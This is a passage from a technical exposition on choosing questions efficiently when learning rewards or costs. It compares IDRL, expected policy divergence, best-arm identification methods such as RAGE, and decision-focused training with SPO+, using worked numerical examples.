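An earlier method asks how much an answer would change what the robot does. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, call its score expected policy divergence. The robot first works out its next policy $\tilde\pi$ from the ratings it already has. It then imagines that the person gives behaviour $o$ a rating of $R$, updates its reward model and works out the policy $\pi^*_{o,R}$ that it would adopt instead. The score is the average difference between the two policies over the ratings it might receive:

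$$\mathrm{EPD}(o)=\mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_{o,R}\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The robot asks only if the score reaches a threshold set by the designer, so it has a rule for when to stop. In Lindner and colleagues' experiments, IDRL instead asked a fixed number of questions.

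Daniel and colleagues compared their method, expected policy divergence, with probability of improvement, which selects the behaviour most likely to beat the best one rated so far. On a simulated reaching task for a five-jointed arm, both methods learned equally good policies. Expected policy divergence generated more questions early on but stopped after about 400 attempts, when the policy had settled, while probability of improvement kept generating them. On a simulated task of swinging a pendulum upright, expected policy divergence did slightly better with fewer than half the questions. On a real robot, it learned the swing in all three trials after an average of about eight ratings, all given by the researchers.

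However, a large change in the policy may not be a large improvement. In the snack example, switching to the other drink changes what the robot does as much as switching to the other snack, but gains almost nothing. The method can also stop too early in cases like the flatmates example, where no single answer changes the decision. In the Gaussian version of IDRL, each relevant answer reduces the variance whether or not it changes the policy by itself.

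IDRL outperformed expected policy divergence in the grid experiments, but Lindner and colleagues did not test the strongest version of expected policy divergence. To avoid averaging over many ratings, Daniel and colleagues had tried using only an optimistic rating, only a pessimistic one, or one of each. Lindner and colleagues used the optimistic version, which had needed more questions than the other two. Suppose the robot expects the apple to be worth 3, give or take 2, and the corn 2, give or take 1. Ratings have a typical error of 1, and the robot currently takes the apple route. A high rating for the apple would leave it on that route, and a rating of 3 for the corn would raise the corn's estimate to only 2.5, still below the apple's. The optimistic version therefore gives no reason to ask about either. But a rating of 1 for the apple, which the pessimistic version would use, would lower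 the apple's estimate to 1.4 and send the robot to the corn.

Expected policy divergence also takes a lot of computation, because the robot must work out a new policy for every question it considers. Lindner and colleagues could not run it on the corridor or MuJoCo tasks. IDRL works out only its candidate policies, however many questions it scores.

### Later tests by other researchers

Two groups tested IDRL in 2026 on recorded behaviour, where the learner can't try anything new. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allowed only ten comparisons per task. On ten robot-arm tasks, IDRL averaged 57.0, while a method that picks clips on which several reward models disagree averaged 30.4. Random questions combined with a deliberately cautious reward estimate scored 25.0. But on six maze tasks for the ant robot, that combination scored 51.7 and IDRL 52.8, so choosing questions carefully made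 little difference there.

Their own method, OPRIDE, scored 65.3 on the arm tasks and 56.8 on the mazes. It trains several reward models and computes a value function for each, which estimates the return from any point in the recordings. It then picks the two clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ for which some pair of value functions disagrees most about the difference:

$$\big|\,[V_i(\tau_1)-V_i(\tau_2)]-[V_j(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_2)]\,\big|$$

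If one function rates the first clip 8 higher than the second and another rates it 6 lower, the score is 14. Anything that adds equally to both clips cancels out, as in IDRL. But OPRIDE uses the largest disagreement instead of a variance and needs no Laplace approximation.

Some of OPRIDE's lead may come from another feature, which gives less weight to future reward where the value functions disagree. Yang and colleagues kept this feature and changed only how they chose the questions. On a sweeping task, their method of choosing questions scored 78.5 and random choice scored 28.7. On a button-pressing task, the scores were 77.7 and 77.2. They also describe IDRL as seeking information about the reward function, which is not its target, so it is unclear how closely their version of IDRL follows the original.

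Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, asked for exact rewards at individual moments in the recordings instead of comparisons. They measured what percentage of the recorded states each method had to label before the learned policy reached a given share of the performance possible with every label. The results are averages over 50 runs:

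| Task and target | IDRL | Random | SURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 95% of full performance | 0.32 | 2.25 | 0.20 |
| Large maze, 95% | 0.64 | 2.88 | 0.15 |
| HalfCheetah, 80% | 2.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah, 95% | 6.18 | 7.06 | 0.71 |

IDRL needed far fewer labels than random selection in the mazes, but six times as many to reach 80 per cent on HalfCheetah, or roughly 4,400 of about 200,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that differences in return are easy to estimate from a few labels in a simple maze but much harder in HalfCheetah, which has more joints and more varied recordings. They had to estimate each candidate's return from the recordings, whereas the original method could run the policy in a simulator. Errors in those estimates may therefore explain the failure, although IDRL also did worse than random questions on HalfCheetah in Lindner and colleagues' own experiments.

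SURE, Zhang and colleagues' own method, chooses queries without comparing candidates. It builds on an upper bound that they proved, under simplifying assumptions, for the regret of the learned policy. One part of the bound depends only on the recordings, so no choice of labels can reduce it. The other part depends on how uncertain the rewards are in states that the optimal policy visits. That policy is unknown, so SURE favours states from which the learner's current policy is likely to reach the states with the highest estimated value. It multiplies a measure of this likelihood by a measure of uncertainty about the state's reward.

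On the food grid, SURE might query the cherry, which IDRL would skip. Even so, SURE needed the fewest labels on every task in the table, perhaps because it does not depend on accurate estimates of small differences in return. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), an earlier approach to the same labelling problem, passes the labels to the policy learner without building a reward model.

The form of the questions may also matter more than which ones are chosen. In one experiment in *LEMUR* (2026), random questions achieved most of the possible return, and choosing the pairs of clips the learner was most uncertain about added only a modest gain. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered significantly more. The experiment did not include a method based on differences between candidate policies.

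### Reducing the cost

Most of IDRL's extra computing time goes to training a policy for each plausible reward function, and some goes to drawing those functions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the computation needed to draw them when the reward model is a neural network. They find a small number of directions in which the network's weights vary most during early training, and track uncertainty only along those directions. Unlike a last-layer method, this can cover uncertainty about the features. They choose questions by information gain about the whole reward model, but IDRL could use the same draws as its candidate reward functions.

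The policies would still need training. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this work by retraining only occasionally and collecting questions in batches, which several people can answer at once. Like IDRL, it trains policies on sampled rewards and asks people to compare the policies' behaviour. But it selects the comparisons by D-optimal design, a statistical method that reduces the joint uncertainty about all the reward parameters, so it still tries to learn the whole reward.

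## How many questions it takes to find the best option

In their experiments, Lindner and colleagues gave IDRL a fixed number of questions, with no guarantee about how often its final policy would be the best one. In best-arm identification, the designer instead chooses a confidence level, and the learner tries to reach it with as few questions as possible. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each option is like an arm, and a player pays for every pull while working out which arm is best.

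*Towards Optimal and Efficient Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Zaki, Mohan and Gopalan, 2019) describes a method for finding the best option as having a sampling rule for choosing the next measurement, a stopping rule for deciding when to stop, and a recommendation rule for naming the winner. If the designer accepts an error rate of $\delta$, the method must name the best option with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the true values are.

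### Learning about one option by measuring another

In the simplest version of the problem, measuring one option gives no information about the others. In *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014) studied the case where options share features. Each option is a list of feature amounts $z$, and its value is the weighted sum $z^{\top}\theta$. The learner doesn't know the weights $\theta$, and measuring an option gives its value plus a random error. Because every option uses the same weights, measuring one also gives information about the others.

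The most useful option to measure may be a bad one. In Soare and colleagues' test problem, the best option consists of one unit of feature 1 and is worth 2. Its closest rival has slightly less of feature 1 and 0.01 units of feature 2, and is worth 0.0001 less. A third option consists of feature 2 alone and is worth nothing. Almost all the doubt about which of the two leaders is better comes from the weight of feature 2, and an error in that weight changes the estimated difference between them by only a hundredth as much. A learner that mostly measures the worthless option therefore needs about 40,000 times fewer measurements than one that measures only the two leaders.

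Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, went further by allowing what the learner can measure to differ from the options it must choose among, which they call the transductive case. In one of their examples, a bartender lets a customer taste affordable whiskies in order to recommend an expensive one. In another, a house buyer answers questions about single attributes, such as school quality or distance to work, but must choose between whole houses.

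The results of Fiez and colleagues also apply to policies, which they don't discuss, because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. The unknown vector $\theta$ lists the states' rewards, an option $z$ lists a policy's visitation frequencies, and a measurement $x$ is a question. On the food grid, with the foods in the order cherry, pear, apple, corn, the apple route is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a rating of the apple is (0, 0, 1, 0). The robot can ask about the apple alone even though it can't follow a route that collects only the apple, and it can ask about the pear even though no candidate route collects it.

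### The fewest measurements that could be enough

Fiez and colleagues proved a lower bound on the average number of measurements, $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, that any method with error rate $\delta$ must take. If the errors follow a normal distribution with variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\;\ge\;\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{z\neq z^*}\;\frac{(z^*-z)^{\top}A(\lambda)^{-1}(z^*-z)}{\big((z^*-z)^{\top}\theta\big)^2},\qquad A(\lambda)=\sum_x\lambda_x\,xx^{\top}$$

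where $z^*$ is the best option and $\lambda_x$ is the share of measurements that go to question $x$.

- The logarithm is the price of confidence. It is 2.1 at 95 per cent confidence and 6.0 at 99.9 per cent, so much greater certainty costs less than three times as much.
- The top of the fraction measures how uncertain the difference between the best option and a rival remains, per measurement, under the chosen shares. If each feature can be measured separately, it is the sum of $(z^*_i-z_i)^2/\lambda_i$ over the features, and features on which the two options agree drop out.
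- The bottom is the square of the gap in value, so halving the gap quadruples the number of measurements.
- The maximum picks the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the minimum picks the shares that deal with that rival best.

Suppose the learner can measure each of ten features separately. Two options share eight features. The first also has feature 1 and the second has feature 2, and the first is worth 0.5 more. If the learner splits its measurements evenly between features 1 and 2, the numerator is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4. Dividing by 0.5² gives 16, and multiplying by 2.12, the logarithm at 95 per cent confidence, gives about 34 measurements. If the learner spreads its measurements evenly over all ten features, the numerator is 1/0.1 + 1/0.1 = 20 and the bound rises to about 170.

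| How the learner divides its measurements | Share spent on features 1 and 2 | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To learn the difference between the options | 100% | 34 |
| Equally over all ten features | 20% | 170 |
| To learn each option's total value as precisely as possible | 15% | 226 |

The plan in the last row, called G-optimal design, estimates every option's value as precisely as possible, which is a standard aim in statistics. In this example it does worse than spreading the measurements evenly. The eight shared features make up most of each option's value, so the plan uses 85 per cent of its measurements on them, but their contribution cancels when the options are compared. Soare and colleagues proposed choosing measurements to estimate the differences between options instead. They showed that this can be better by an arbitrarily large factor, although the two plans have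 similar worst-case guarantees.

The figures in the table should all be twice as high, at 68, 339 and 452. The proof by Fiez and colleagues treats each measurement as carrying double the information it does, so their bound is valid but too low. Some of these measurements are needed only because the learner doesn't know the size of the gap. A learner that knew one option was better by exactly 0.5, but not which one, could reach 95 per cent confidence with 44 measurements split between features 1 and 2. Without that knowledge, it must also rule out that the second option is better by a tiny amount.

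When comparing two policies, the ideal share of questions about each state is proportional to the difference in how often the policies visit it. If one policy visits a state three more times than its rival does, and the rival visits another state one more time, the learner should ask about the first state three times as often as the second. With several rivals, the learner has to compromise between the shares that are best for each comparison.

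### Eliminating options in rounds

A learner can't simply follow the best shares in the formula, because they depend on which option is best and by how much. Fiez and colleagues' algorithm, RAGE (randomized adaptive gap elimination), finds them as it goes. It starts with every option in contention and repeats these steps, where $t$ is the number of the round:

1. Find the shares of measurements that make the most uncertain difference between any two remaining options as certain as possible.
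2. Take enough measurements to know every such difference to within $2^{-(t+2)}$, which is 1/8 in the first round.
3. Drop every option whose estimated value is behind another's by at least that much.
4. If more than one option remains, start the next round with half the margin.

With high probability, the first round removes every option that is worse than the best by more than 1/4, the second removes every option worse by more than 1/8, and so on. The best option survives because no rival can appear ahead of it by the full margin unless an estimate is off by more than the measurements allow. As options drop out, the learner can ignore features that only they had and concentrate on what separates the rest. It can still ask about a dropped option if that helps.

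Once an option is clearly behind, RAGE no longer considers it, whereas IDRL relies on its random draws to leave it out.

A plan fixed in advance cannot narrow its focus in this way. Suppose 100 flats come in 50 pairs, and the flats in each pair are nearly identical. Finding the best pair takes 2,000 measurements, and finding the better flat within a pair takes 1,000. A learner that adapts can find the best pair first and then compare only its two flats, for a total of 3,000 measurements. A fixed plan needs 50,000, because any pair could be the best and so it must include enough measurements to separate the flats in all 50. Fiez and colleagues used a construction like this to prove that a fixed plan can need about $d$ times as many measurements, where $d$ is the number of features.

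Not every problem allows such savings. In *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, Maiti, Xu and Jamieson (2026) studied how many measurements it takes to guarantee finding an option within $\epsilon$ of the best for every set of weights. For several common kinds of choice, such as picking a fixed number of items from a list, adapting to earlier results reduces this number by at most a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, there may be no clearly bad options to drop early.

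They also built a problem where adapting helps far more. It has $k$ groups of options, each with its own $d$ features. Finding the best option in a group takes about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ measurements, but estimating that option's value without identifying it takes only about $d/\epsilon^2$. The learner can therefore estimate the best value in every group first, then search only the most promising group. With 100 groups of 10 features, ignoring constants, this takes $1{,}100/\epsilon^2$ measurements, compared with $10{,}000/\epsilon^2$ for a simple plan that searches every group.

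RAGE's guarantee is within constant and logarithmic factors of the lower bound, but these factors can be large. In the example with ten features, its first round alone takes about 2,700 measurements, 40 times the corrected minimum. In their simulations, Fiez and colleagues allowed an error rate of 5 per cent, but none of the methods they tested ever chose the wrong option, which suggests that such methods are more cautious than they need to be. RAGE clearly beat a fixed plan, and it also beat two earlier adaptive methods on problems with many options. One measured every option at least once, and the other tried to learn the options' values instead of their differences.

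### Stopping when no rival can still win

The learner doesn't need accurate weights to stop. Let $C$ be the set of weights that are still plausible, built so that it contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$, and let $\hat z$ be the option that currently looks best. Zaki and colleagues' rule is to stop when

$$\max_{z}\;\max_{\theta\in C}\;\theta^{\top}(z-\hat z)\;\le\;0$$

This means that no plausible weights rank any rival above $\hat z$. The left side is the maximum regret of $\hat z$ over the plausible rewards, which Regan and Boutilier's learner is designed to reduce. In the example, the learner can stop without having learned anything about the eight shared features.

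The set $C$ has to be larger than an ordinary 95 per cent confidence region. A learner that ran a standard test after every answer would have many chances to stop on a lucky streak, so the guarantee must cover every point at which it might stop. Choosing each question in response to earlier answers requires a larger set still. The bound that Soare and colleagues used for this case increases the margin of error by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, so a problem with ten features could need ten times as many measurements.

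A learner can avoid this by working in phases, fixing its questions at the start of each phase and using only that phase's answers to decide which options to drop. In simulations with 2 to 10 features, this method needed hardly any more measurements as features were added, while the fixed plans and a method that adapted after every answer needed many more. RAGE works in a similar way, with the drawback that it throws away the answers from earlier rounds.

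Identifying the better of two almost equal options with confidence can take a very large number of questions. For an apple worth 2 and corn worth 1.99, with a rating error of 1, the corrected bound is about 170,000 ratings at 95 per cent confidence. If the options are exactly equal, the stopping rule may never be satisfied.

The designer can fix this by replacing the 0 in the stopping rule with a tolerance $\epsilon$. The learner stops when no plausible weights put a rival ahead by more than $\epsilon$, and its regret is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot only has to rule out that the apple is worse by more than 0.1, and the bound falls to about 1,400. Fiez and colleagues note that RAGE can easily stop early in this way. The designer has to set the tolerance according to how much an error would matter to the person.

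### When people compare instead of rating

The lower bound for comparisons has the same form, except that a measure of how differently two sets of weights predict the answers replaces the squared gap. The two options in the example differ by 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=1$ predicts that the person picks the better one 62 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 70 comparisons, almost the same as the 68 separate ratings. If each answer instead stated how much better the first option is, with an error of variance 1, the bound would fall to 17 answers.

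A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, so the bound never falls below about three comparisons, however strong the preference. An answer that is easy to predict also gives little information about the exact size of the difference between the options. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) accounts for this by weighting each comparison by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the person picks the first option. The weight is 0.25 for a tie and 0.05 for two options that differ by 3.

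Zhao and Jun want to predict the preferred response in every pair, not just find one winner. Their simpler method asks about the pair whose confidence interval would have to shrink the most before it excluded 0, which represents a tie. If one pair's interval runs from 1 to 5 and another's from −0.4 to 0.5, it asks about the second, although the first is much wider. In an example with $d$ separate features, where one preference has a small strength $\epsilon$ and the others have strength 1, the method reduces the number of labels from about $d/\epsilon^2$ to about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With ten features and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 110 labels instead of 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

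Some researchers argue that a reward model for a language model should also be able to predict which of two losing responses is better. A learner that will only use the best option doesn't need that information, and a method that seeks it may use most of its questions on two poor options that are nearly tied.

In *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) show that a learner looking for the best $k$ of $n$ options has to get the order right only in boundary pairs, which have one option inside the top $k$ and one outside. With 100 options and $k=1$, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are boundary pairs. The learner may still compare two losing options if the answer helps to place one of them relative to the winner. The learner stops when, for every boundary pair, the values that best fit the answers explain them much better than any values that reverse the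 pair's order.

They proved that this method reaches the lower bound as the permitted error rate approaches zero. In their simulations at an error rate of 1 per cent, the method beat earlier ones when the options' values were drawn at random from a fixed range. But when the values were equally spaced, so that adding options widened the range, it needed more comparisons as $n$ grew, while a rival method did not. This happened because the stopping rule demands more comparisons than necessary when the values are far apart. Even a learner that knew the ideal shares in advance could need more comparisons than earlier methods if it used this rule.

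People's choices may not fit a single scale of values. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, assume only that one option beats every other more than half the time. Suppose this winner beats option A in 51 per cent of comparisons, but option B beats A in 90 per cent. The number of comparisons needed varies with the inverse square of the distance from 50 per cent, so ruling out A takes about 1,600 times as many comparisons against the winner as against B. But the learner first has to find B, and with many options the search may take more comparisons than it saves. Saad and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an option that nearly ties with the winner can't lose badly to anything else, so this shortcut doesn't exist.

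Counting questions also treats them all as equally burdensome. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) instead gives a lower bound on total cost for comparisons between language models. The same change is easy to make for ratings. If a rating of feature 1 costs four times as much as a rating of feature 2, the plan with the lowest total cost in the example asks about feature 1 half as often.

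### What the guarantees assume

The first assumption is that an option's value is a weighted sum of known features. When the features are visitation frequencies and each state has its own reward, the sum is exact, but the learner must know the frequencies. If the learner believes the robot always reaches the apple, but the robot reaches it only eight times in ten, the learner can be confident and wrong. When a designer summarises thousands of states with a few features, the weighted sum may not equal the option's true value. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) extends the transductive case to rewards that are not exactly linear, and *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* (2026) extends it to rewards that are only partly linear. The questions must also cover every feature that separates the options, or no number of answers will be enough to find the best one.

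The second assumption is that errors are independent, so that they average out. This is hard to satisfy with one person, because someone who has rated the apple once will probably remember the rating and repeat it. 34 ratings of the same food may therefore contain little more information than one. Errors can also be consistently too high or too low. If the person always underrates feature 1 by 0.6, the estimated gap in the example settles at −0.1, and the learner becomes increasingly certain of the wrong option. The counts are more realistic when many people with similar preferences answer, or when the questions vary.

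Finally, these methods work from a list of options, and for the robot with 100 squares the list would hold about $10^{60}$ policies. The length of RAGE's rounds depends only on the logarithm of this number, so a round would be about 64 times as long as with two options, given the same uncertainty about differences. But no computer could go through the list. Zaki and colleagues reported that they could not get RAGE to work even on ordinary problems, because of the optimisation it requires. A learner with many possible policies therefore needs a short list of candidates, such as those IDRL draws, and the guarantee then covers only the policies on that list.

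## Training predictions by the decisions they lead to

The methods so far choose questions by their effect on the decision, but most of them then fit the reward in the usual way, to explain the answers as well as possible. Researchers who study problems such as delivery routes and pricing also use the decision when they fit their models.

In the standard procedure, predict-then-optimize, a model predicts unknown costs and a solver finds the plan with the lowest predicted cost. A delivery firm might predict the travel time on each road from the weather and the hour, then compute the fastest route. Normally the firm would train the model to minimize the squared error of its predictions. In decision-focused learning, it trains the model on the quality of the resulting plan instead.

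Suppose two routes have true costs of 10 and 11. One model predicts 30 and 31. Its squared error is 20² + 20² = 800, but the solver still picks the cheaper route. Another model predicts 10.8 and 10.4. Its squared error is only 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, but the solver picks the second route, which costs the firm 1 more than the first.

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, measure this loss by

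$$\ell(\hat c,c)=c^{\top}w^*(\hat c)-c^{\top}w^*(c)$$

where $c$ lists the true costs, $\hat c$ lists the predicted costs, and $w^*(c)$ is the cheapest plan for costs $c$, written as a list of how much it uses each road. The first term is the true cost of the plan that the solver picks from the predictions, and the second is the true cost of the best plan. This decision loss is regret, with costs in place of rewards. If ties counted in the model's favour, a model could avoid all loss by predicting zero for every road, so Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the solver picks the worst of any tied plans.

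### A substitute for the decision loss

Most models learn in small steps, using the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. This doesn't work with the decision loss, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the second model lowers its first prediction from 10.8 to 10.7, the solver still picks the second route. The loss stays at 1 until that prediction falls below 10.4, then drops straight to 0. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows that averaging over random variation in the true costs doesn't help, because the plan depends only on the prediction.

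Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the decision loss with SPO+ (from "smart predict-then-optimize"), which is never smaller than the decision loss and has a usable slope. Let $z(c)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan under costs $c$. They derive SPO+ in four steps:

1. Every plan that is optimal for $\hat c$ has the same predicted cost, $z(\hat c)$. For any number $\alpha$, they can therefore subtract $\alpha$ times the plan's predicted cost and add $\alpha z(\hat c)$ back without changing the loss:
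$$\ell(\hat c,c)=\max_{w\in W^*(\hat c)}(c-\alpha\hat c)^{\top}w+\alpha z(\hat c)-z(c)$$
Here $W^*(\hat c)$ is the set of plans that tie for cheapest under the predictions.
2. They take the maximum over the set $S$ of all feasible plans, which can only raise the value.
3. They set $\alpha=2$. A larger $\alpha$ would give a tighter bound, but a model can achieve much the same effect by scaling up its predictions.
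4. They replace $z(\hat c)$ with $\hat c^{\top}w^*(c)$, the predicted cost of the plan that is truly best. This cannot be less than $z(\hat c)$, the lowest predicted cost of any plan.

The result is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_{w\in S}\,(c-2\hat c)^{\top}w+2\hat c^{\top}w^*(c)-z(c)$$

The first term is a maximum of linear functions of the prediction and the second is linear, so SPO+ is convex. It therefore has no false low points where training could get stuck.

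For the two routes, SPO+ simplifies to $\max\{0,\,1-2d\}$, where $d$ is the predicted cost of the second route minus that of the first. The predictions of 30 and 31 give $d=1$ and a loss of 0. The predictions of 10.8 and 10.4 give $d=-0.4$ and a loss of 1.8. Following the slope now lowers the first prediction and raises the second. Moving each by 0.5 gives 10.3 and 10.9, and the solver picks the right route. Finding this direction requires solving only one more planning problem, with costs $2\hat c-c$. SPO+ stays positive until $d$ reaches half the true difference, so it also penalises a model that picks the right route by too narrow a margin.

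Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the form of the model, minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss. The proof assumes that the best plan for the average costs is unique, that any costs are possible, and that their distribution is symmetric around the average. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Liu and Grigas (2021) later proved upper limits on how much decision loss can remain when SPO+ is close to its minimum.

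Training with SPO+ can lead to the wrong decision when costs are skewed. Suppose the first route costs 1 more than the second on six days in ten and 10 less on the other four, and the firm can't tell beforehand which days are which. The first route is cheaper by 3.4 on average. But SPO+ is lowest when the model predicts that the second route is cheaper by 0.5, so the solver picks the second route every day. A model trained on squared error would predict the average costs, and the solver would pick the first route.

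### When ordinary prediction does as well

When the total cost is a weighted sum of the unknown costs, the plan that is best for the average costs has the lowest expected cost. Squared error is smallest when the model predicts those averages, so with enough data and a suitable model, ordinary training also leads to the best plan.

Decision-focused training helps most when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true averages. Liu illustrates this with a route that always costs 1 and another whose cost depends on a feature $x$, such as the weather. That cost follows a curve, but the firm fits a straight line. The least-squares line fits the data well but leads the firm to switch routes at $x=4$, when it should switch at about $x=1$. A line that fits much worse can lead it to switch at the right point.

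Elmachtoub and Grigas tested this on a grid with 40 road segments. They trained linear models on costs that followed polynomials of different degrees and ran 50 simulations for each setting. At degrees 1 and 2, least squares did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally did best. With 5,000 training examples, random forests, a more flexible method, did about as well as SPO+ without using the planning problem in training.

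If the model can represent the true averages, it may even learn more slowly with decision-focused training because, as Liu explains, the decision loss discards much of the information in the data. It treats predictions of 10 and 11 the same as predictions of 30 and 31, whereas squared error uses the full difference between each prediction and the observed cost. The discarded information may also matter later. If a third route opened with a predicted cost of 20, the model that predicts 30 and 31 would choose it, at twice the cost of the best route.

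### Buying labels near a boundary

The plan changes only when the predicted costs cross a boundary where two plans tie. In Liu's example, measuring costs when $x$ is above 4 mainly improves the fit of the line, because the better route there is already clear. Measurements near $x=1$ help find the point where the firm should switch routes.

Liu, Grigas and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization*, use the distance to the nearest boundary to decide which cases to label. A label here is a measurement of all the costs in one case, such as every road's travel time on one day. If $S$ has corners $v_1,\dots,v_K$, each of which is a possible plan, the distance is

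$$\nu(\hat c)=\min_{v_j\neq w^*(\hat c)}\frac{\hat c^{\top}(v_j-w^*(\hat c))}{\lVert v_j-w^*(\hat c)\rVert}$$

The numerator is the predicted extra cost of the rival plan, and the denominator measures how much the two plans differ. Predictions of 10 and 11 are 1/√2 = 0.71 from the boundary, while 10 and 20 are 7.1 away. If the total error in the two predictions is less than this distance, the solver picks the same plan as it would with the true averages, so a label for that case could not improve the plan.

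At first, the learner requests a label for every case to get a rough model. It then goes through new cases in batches that double in size, and requests a label only if the prediction is closer to a boundary than a set threshold. After each batch, it drops models that fit the new labels clearly worse than the best one, refits the model and, after the first batch, lowers the threshold.

The savings depend on how many cases lie near a boundary. Suppose the share of cases within distance $r$ of a boundary shrinks at least as fast as $r^{\kappa}$ as $r$ gets smaller. Liu and colleagues proved that, under some other conditions, a learner trained directly on the decision loss needs a number of labels for $T$ cases that grows no faster than about $T^{1-\kappa/4}$ when $\kappa$ is below 4. With $\kappa=2$ and 10,000 cases, this is about 100 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap between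 the expected decision loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks at least about as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, as it would if the learner had labelled every case.

Because the decision loss is hard to minimise, Liu and colleagues also proved results for substitutes such as SPO+ and squared error, under stricter conditions. In one example with squared error, they showed that 10,225 labels are enough for their method to reach an accuracy that ordinary training needs at least 19,962 labels to reach. However, the learner had to look through about 268 million unlabelled cases to choose which ones to label. The method therefore suits problems where unlabelled cases are plentiful but labels are hard to obtain.

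They also tested the method on three tasks with simulated data. Two were to find the shortest path through a grid of streets. In the third, a retailer priced three items for each customer and could survey customers about what they would buy. The table shows the regret of ordinary training divided by the regret of the boundary method with the same number of labels, averaged over 30 trials. Values above 1 favour the boundary method.

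| Task | Possible plans | Both methods trained with SPO+ | Both trained with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 grid | 6 | 108 | 5.2 |
| 5-by-5 grid | 70 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Pricing | 10 | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The grid results use 5,000 labels. The pricing results use an average of about 1,050 labels with SPO+ and 288 with squared error. In the last cell, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so neither method was clearly better.

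The factor of 108 comes from a problem that suits the method unusually well. Liu and colleagues built the smaller grid so that 97 per cent of cases came from groups where the best path was clear, and ordinary training used nearly all its labels on them. In the larger grid, 15 per cent of cases came from groups near a boundary, and these were spread over 32 boundaries. The two grids also had different costs and noise, so the results don't show how grid size alone affects the benefit.

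### Comparing directions instead of sizes

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* that the boundary method treats all cases below the threshold alike. The method also has to compare rival plans for every case, which can take a lot of computation when there are many constraints. Their alternative chooses a label without a solver.

The scale of the predicted costs, like the scale of a reward, never affects which plan is best. Wan and colleagues therefore scale each list of predictions to length 1 and measure how much the remaining models disagree about its direction:

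$$U(x)=\max_{h_1,h_2}\left\lVert\frac{h_1(x)}{\lVert h_1(x)\rVert}-\frac{h_2(x)}{\lVert h_2(x)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

where $h_1(x)$ and $h_2(x)$ are two models' predictions for case $x$.

Suppose two models remain, and each predicts the costs of two routes. For a rainy day, one predicts 10 and 11 and the other 30 and 33. For a dry day, one predicts 10 and 11 and the other 11 and 10. The ordinary distance between the predictions is 29.7 for the rainy day and 1.4 for the dry day, so a learner that picks cases in proportion to this distance would measure a rainy day 95 per cent of the time. But both models lead to the same route in the rain. Their predictions for the rainy day point in the same direction, so the directional score is zero, and a learner that uses this score always measures a dry day.

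A difference in direction doesn't always affect the plan. If one model predicted 10 and 11 for a foggy day and the other predicted 10 and 20, they would agree on the route. But the score would be 0.27, compared with 0.10 for the dry day, so the learner would measure the foggy day more often.

After each measurement, the learner drops any model whose decision loss on the data is too far above the lowest. It gives more weight to results from cases it rarely picks, so that its choice of cases doesn't bias the comparison. Wan and colleagues proved that the learner needs at most about $1/\epsilon^2$ labels, the usual rate for ordinary training, to reach a decision loss within $\epsilon$ of the best model's. They assume a finite list of models whose predictions all stay a minimum angle away from any boundary.

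They also proved that if every worse model's decision loss exceeds the best model's by at least some fixed amount, the learner eventually eliminates all the worse models. A learner that uses ordinary distance and squared error may never do so. But the two learners differ in both how they choose cases and which loss they use to eliminate models, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

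Wan and colleagues' experiments separate the two changes. They used a set of more than 60,000 patient records, divided into 15 types of patient, and five models for predicting heart disease. Four had learned from between 10 and 100 records and the fifth from 10,000. The learner had to find the best model by choosing which type of patient to test next. The table shows how much the decision loss exceeded that of the best model, in per cent, over 100 trials:

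| Cost of missing a disease relative to a false alarm | Squared error, ordinary distance | Squared error, direction | Decision loss, ordinary distance | Decision loss, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.13 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 10.45 | 10.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 16.07 | 18.15 | 2.43 | 0.00 |
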